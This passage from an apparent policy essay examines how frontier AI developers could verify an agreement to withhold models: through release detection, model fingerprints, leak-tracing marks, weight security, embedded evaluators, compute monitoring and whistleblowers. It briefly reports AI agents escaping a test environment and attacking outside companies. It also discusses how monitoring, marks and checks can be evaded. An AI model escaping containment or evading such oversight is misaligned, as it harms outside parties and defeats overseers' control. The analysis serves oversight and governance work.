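Each developer could make its promise more credible by depositing money with a trustee, who would keep it if the developer broke the agreement. To deter a company that would gain $850 million by breaking the agreement and had an even chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be at least $1.7 billion. But a court might see the deposit as a disguised penalty, and paying each other to stay off the market is the kind of agreement competition law exists to prevent. Private developers would probably need a government's help to make a conditional promise binding.

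### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the leading laboratories asked for that help on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. The request had 1,134 signatories at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Fortune, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

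*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's text. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing it.

This was a more realistic request than the 2023 letter's six-month pause. The signatories worked at the companies that would have to slow down, and they recognised that nobody yet had the tools to make a slowdown work. But they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, say when a slowdown would be necessary, or promise to do anything themselves, so someone who thought it wouldn't be necessary for ten years could have signed.

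The companies' reactions showed how loosely the letter was worded. OpenAI endorsed it and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to thezvi. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The subscribers' lawyers later cited the letter as a sign that the alleged conspiracy had begun by July, although the signatories were asking a government to act.

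Employees may have more influence through their choice of employer than as signatories. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is a form of enforcement that needs no law. It probably works for practices that hurt a company much less than losing good researchers would, but it is much less likely to make a company give up a large market.

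### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei published that second essay on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or stop training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
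3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would fill the largest gap in the American rules, because the government could act before release and wouldn't have to rely on fines. Amodei also wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, which Anthropic had complained about in June. He argues that only a law can guarantee that everyone complies, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

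Anthropic has started some of this before any law requires it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which suggests how much longer he thinks a company can wait if its competitors have to wait too.

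David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He described audits and evaluators as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $68 billion, and half the revenue of one earning $100 million.

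But the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so most start-ups would be exempt. Defining the frontier is harder. If the law covers only models close to the current best, developers can freely publish the weights of anything a little behind, including models that governments considered too dangerous to release a year earlier. If it covers every model above a fixed level of ability, smaller companies will eventually reach that level and have to pay. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise, which Sacks wants to protect.

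Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the person proposing the rules as much as to the rules. He agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company has an obvious interest in keeping the current ranking. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the details of the rules, though it applies less to a law that lets officials block Anthropic's own models.

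Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His own plan raises the same worry. He thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait delayed progress by a full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on chips, restrictions on China's remote access to data centres, and better security for weights, but these measures would not stop Moonshot from publishing a model it had already trained.

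*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

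Congress passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have said AI regulation will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and that they are unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override a veto.

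## What verification would be needed

Penalties deter a developer only if it expects to be caught. To police an agreement not to release a model, outsiders have to check four things, each with a different method.

| What to check | Main method | How hard it is today |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has released the model | Watching public sites and checking customer records | Easy for a public release, hard for a private one |
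| Who leaked it, if it gets out | A different hidden mark in each recipient's copy | Possible, but further training can erase the mark |
| The developer ran the required tests before release | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Possible if the company cooperates |
| Nobody is secretly preparing a model to release | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, checking training logs and protecting whistleblowers | Very hard, because most of the technical tools are not ready |

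### Noticing a release

People notice a model posted for public download almost at once, because whoever posts it wants others to find it. But this is too late to prevent copying, since a connection of 10 gigabits per second can download a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. Quick detection is much more useful for a hosted model, which the developer can still switch off.

A private release is harder to spot, because a developer could give a withheld model to one large customer and neither would have any reason to mention it. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of Microsoft's test in India only by chance. An auditor could check the developer's customer records for such deals and compare the computing power the model uses with what the developer has declared.

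Outsiders can also test a suspicious service's answers to help identify the model behind it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, describes behavioural fingerprints, which are patterns in how a model responds to carefully chosen prompts. Checking a fingerprint doesn't require the weights, so a developer might recognise its stolen model even if the thief sold access to it under another name.

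### Tracing a leaked copy

A fingerprint can show which model a file came from, but not who leaked it. If a developer sends identical files to 1,000 researchers, every copy has the same fingerprint.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to trace modified models back to their originals, using the difference between a model's internal activity when it refuses a request and when it answers one. The method was highly accurate in a test on 76 modified models. The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, merging with other models and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space. It was weaker against changes that break a model's refusals. This is a serious limitation, because someone who wants a leaked model for an attack will probably remove its refusals first.

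To identify the leaker, the developer has to make each copy slightly different. It could train each copy to give one of two odd answers to each of 30 secret questions, choosing the answers at random for each recipient. If the leaked copy still gives all 30 answers, the chance that any of 1,000 innocent recipients was assigned the same set is about one in a million.

Further training can damage the pattern, so the developer may have to accept an imperfect match. The chance that at least one innocent recipient also fits is about 0.4% if the developer accepts 27 matching answers out of 30, but about 51% if it accepts 24, which would make a match useless as evidence.

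*EverTracer* (2025) tested how well such marks last. The researchers marked several models and then fine-tuned them on 6,000, 15,000 or 52,000 examples. Almost no marks made with HashChain, an earlier method, survived. Those made with another earlier method lasted in some models but fell to 0% in others. EverTracer's own method, which trains the model to memorise ordinary text and later checks whether it predicts that text suspiciously well, held up better. The 52,000 examples were the set Stanford had made for Alpaca, so the kind of training people did within weeks of the LLaMA leak could be enough to erase some marks.

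Still, a leaker has to think of doing this before posting the file, and careless leakers don't. Meta and Mistral could probably trace the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, so better marks would have changed little without a penalty for the leaker.

Recipients could also collude by comparing their files and averaging the numbers that differ, which would blur their marks. In 2003, the mathematician Gábor Tardos showed how to design codes that withstand this, but their length grows with the square of the number of colluders. A code that can handle ten colluders has to be about 100 times as long as one that handles a single leaker, and each extra part has to survive fine-tuning too.

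Even a perfect mark can only identify which copy leaked, not who leaked it. The recipient may have been careless, or a hacker may have stolen the file. A contract could deal with this by making each recipient responsible for their copy, however it got out.

### Security against theft

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never discover the theft. An agreement to withhold a model therefore depends on how well each developer guards its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

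| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states' hackers |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

It is hard to say where companies stand on this scale. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, but that doesn't show the company has reached them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has not covered sophisticated insiders since May 2025, so it requires less than SL3 in that respect. No company can credibly claim SL5, which RAND thought was impossible at the time. Most of the companies that Wang and colleagues studied had disclosed nothing that would let the public judge.

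Because the weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them is a promising defence against theft. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. At 10 megabits per second, the trillion-byte file would take more than nine days to copy instead of 13 minutes, which gives the company time to notice. An auditor could test the defences by hiring people to steal a decoy file and then publish only the result.

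### Evaluators inside the companies

To check a developer's claim that it tested a model before release, someone has to see the tests and know that the developer tested the same model it released. In April 2026, for example, AISI tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners had.

Comparing hashes is a simple way to check whether a developer has changed a model between testing and release. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. The developer could give an auditor the hash of the model it tested, along with the date. When the developer releases a model, the auditor could check that the hashes match without holding the weights. A match wouldn't show that the tests were any good, however.

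Judging quality requires people with much more access. Outside evaluators have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's staff may use a dangerous model for months before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's example is the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, well before the final version that outsiders would normally test.

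METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This is encouraging for any agreement between the four, because a shared auditor can tell each company whether the others are complying without any of them having to show its work to a competitor.

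Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Six of them got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners in large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can comment publicly on the redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

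OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors and gave each a different task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Its own findings, subject to redactions |
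| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work goes on, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The limits on publishing are tighter at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. But they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unflattering.

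Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, OpenAI approves who they are, and their access is "not comparable to" an employee's. They will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish anything about it. This is the most awkward restriction for an agreement not to release, because such an agreement covers exactly this kind of model. However, Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will read it.

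Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which sets a lower standard. OpenAI may still widen the access, and Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

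METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show some of what outsiders can achieve. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests of the model supported the conclusion.

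In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict on a different danger, that a model might act against its developer's wishes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read a private version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Under terms that predated the October arrangement, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

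The most important disagreement for release came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a company promises to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to decide when it has. Even with a great deal of access, METR, an outside reviewer, could conclude only that Anthropic might have been wrong.

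None of these evaluators can stop a release, and none certifies that a company ran every required test before a launch. Certifying this would have been useful when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, and evaluators who already have laptops and desks inside the company could do it by checking the dates and hashes.

### Finding a hidden model

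An evaluator can examine only what a company shows it. If a developer signed an agreement and secretly trained another model elsewhere, outsiders would have to find it by other means. Most proposals start from computing power, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

Many of these ideas come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part system.

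1. **Chip records.** Inspectors keep track of who owns each advanced chip, from the factory onwards, so that nobody can quietly collect thousands of them.
2. **Snapshots.** Software built into each chip occasionally records the weights it is working on. Inspectors later collect the records from a random sample of chips.
3. **Training logs.** The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model, and proves to the inspectors that this training produced the weights in the snapshots.

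With random sampling, inspectors can use the snapshots to detect a violation by checking relatively few chips. Suppose a developer uses 5% of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 60 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those chips (1 − 0.95^60). If the run uses only 1% of the chips, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. These numbers hold for a data centre with 10,000 chips or 100,000, because they depend on the share of chips the developer misuses.

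A training log contains the data, the settings and copies of the weights from various points in training. An inspector can pick a stretch at random, rerun it and check whether it leads from one copy to the next. Checking 60 stretches out of 1,000 would take about 6% of the original computation. Even without cheating, two runs never match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a developer might be able to hide a forgery inside them. Shavit left this as an open technical problem.

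Inspectors would also need to know which data centres exist. A site with 100,000 chips of the kind common in 2023 draws around 140 megawatts, more than what 100,000 American homes use, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary building and attract no attention.

Several later proposals build on this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that states could use on each other. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, so that a country doesn't have to trust chips its rival designed. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but that the technology still needs significant progress.

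*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, compares several possible agreements and examines how rival states could check compliance with each. It starts from the premise that states may refuse to sign agreements they can't verify.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 took, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register the hardware. The institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so its treaty is far stricter than an agreement about releases would need to be. The institute acknowledges that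 the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

All these schemes can show that a developer is training a large model, but none can show that it plans to release one. A developer with a finished model needs almost no computing power to publish its weights.

### People who might speak up

Employees can fill part of that gap because they know what the company intends. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). The same arithmetic makes leaks likely when many people have a model, but here it helps the agreement.

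The 1% depends heavily on what happens to people who report. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. These laws help people who report within their own country, but they offer much less to an engineer who wants to tell a foreign inspector about a secret government project, which would be treason in many countries.

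AI agents may also reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. If agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance that someone reports it drops to about 18%.

Some of the necessary parts already exist, but hardly any of them work across borders.

| Check | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Export licences and sellers' own records | A shared register that follows chips after resale |
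| Data-centre inspection | Satellite pictures and electricity records | A right for foreign inspectors to go inside |
| Snapshots and monitoring devices | Chips that can prove which software they are running | Devices that rival states both trust |
| Training logs | Companies' private records | A reliable way to detect a forged log |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in California and the European Union | A safe way to report to another country |

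### Three checks and a shared blind spot

No single check has to be very good if there are several. If three independent checks each have a 0.5 chance of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.875.

But checks are often less independent than they look. Snapshots, training logs and data-centre inspections all start from the same list of known chips, so all three will miss a model trained on chips that aren't on the list.

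Suppose 30% of violations are of this kind. Each check still catches half of all violations, which means that it catches 5/7 of those it has any chance of seeing. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is now

0.7 × (1 − (2/7)³) ≈ 0.68.

Adding more checks of the same type barely helps. Six independent checks would catch about 98% of violations, but six that share this blind spot can catch at most 70%.

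The difference could decide whether a penalty works. A company that stands to gain $850 million from a violation and expects a $1 billion fine will be deterred only if it believes the chance of punishment is at least 85%. Three independent checks would be just enough to deter it, but three checks with the blind spot would not. Adding a whistleblower programme would therefore be better than adding a fourth inspection of the same data centres, since an employee can report a building the inspectors don't know about.

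### Secrecy, cost and smaller training runs

The most common objection is that verification exposes secrets. Developers worry about competitors, governments worry about spies, and a monitor with access to a model's weights could be used to steal them. Hashes and random snapshots reduce this risk because they let inspectors check most things without reading the weights. Human evaluators add a small risk. If each of six METR staff had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking something, the chance of any leak would be about 0.6%, and far more people at the company being evaluated already have access.

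Secrecy does more to limit what the public learns. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and explain roughly what was missing.

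A committee of British MPs then asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Anthropic has a reasonable point, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make AI less safe. But the company could still show the full report in confidence to a few officials at AISI, which already handles unreleased models from several companies.

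Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). For Anthropic, that is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its recent annualized revenue.

Who should pay for verification is a harder question than how much it should cost. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. An auditor that depends on one developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by refusing payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either. Non-profits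 can probably evaluate a handful of companies without payment from them, but not a whole industry. The companies could instead pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators.

The objection about computing power is the most serious in the long run, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Leaving sixteen H100 chips unregistered seems safe because, at about half their top speed, they would need roughly four years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. But if the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months.

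Inspectors could lower the limits, but they would have to monitor many more owners, including universities and small companies. The draft treaty tries to avoid this by also restricting research that makes training more efficient, but that restriction would be very hard to enforce and would stop a lot of harmless work. Open-weight models make the problem worse because a developer can build on one that somebody else has trained. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and checks that cover only large new training runs could miss a model made that way.

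Monitoring would still have some use, because the first developers to reach a new level of ability will probably continue to need enormous data centres. Other countries could use it to learn that such a model was coming, which would give them some time to prepare. It would be much less useful for stopping developers who reach the same level a few years later with a few hundred chips.
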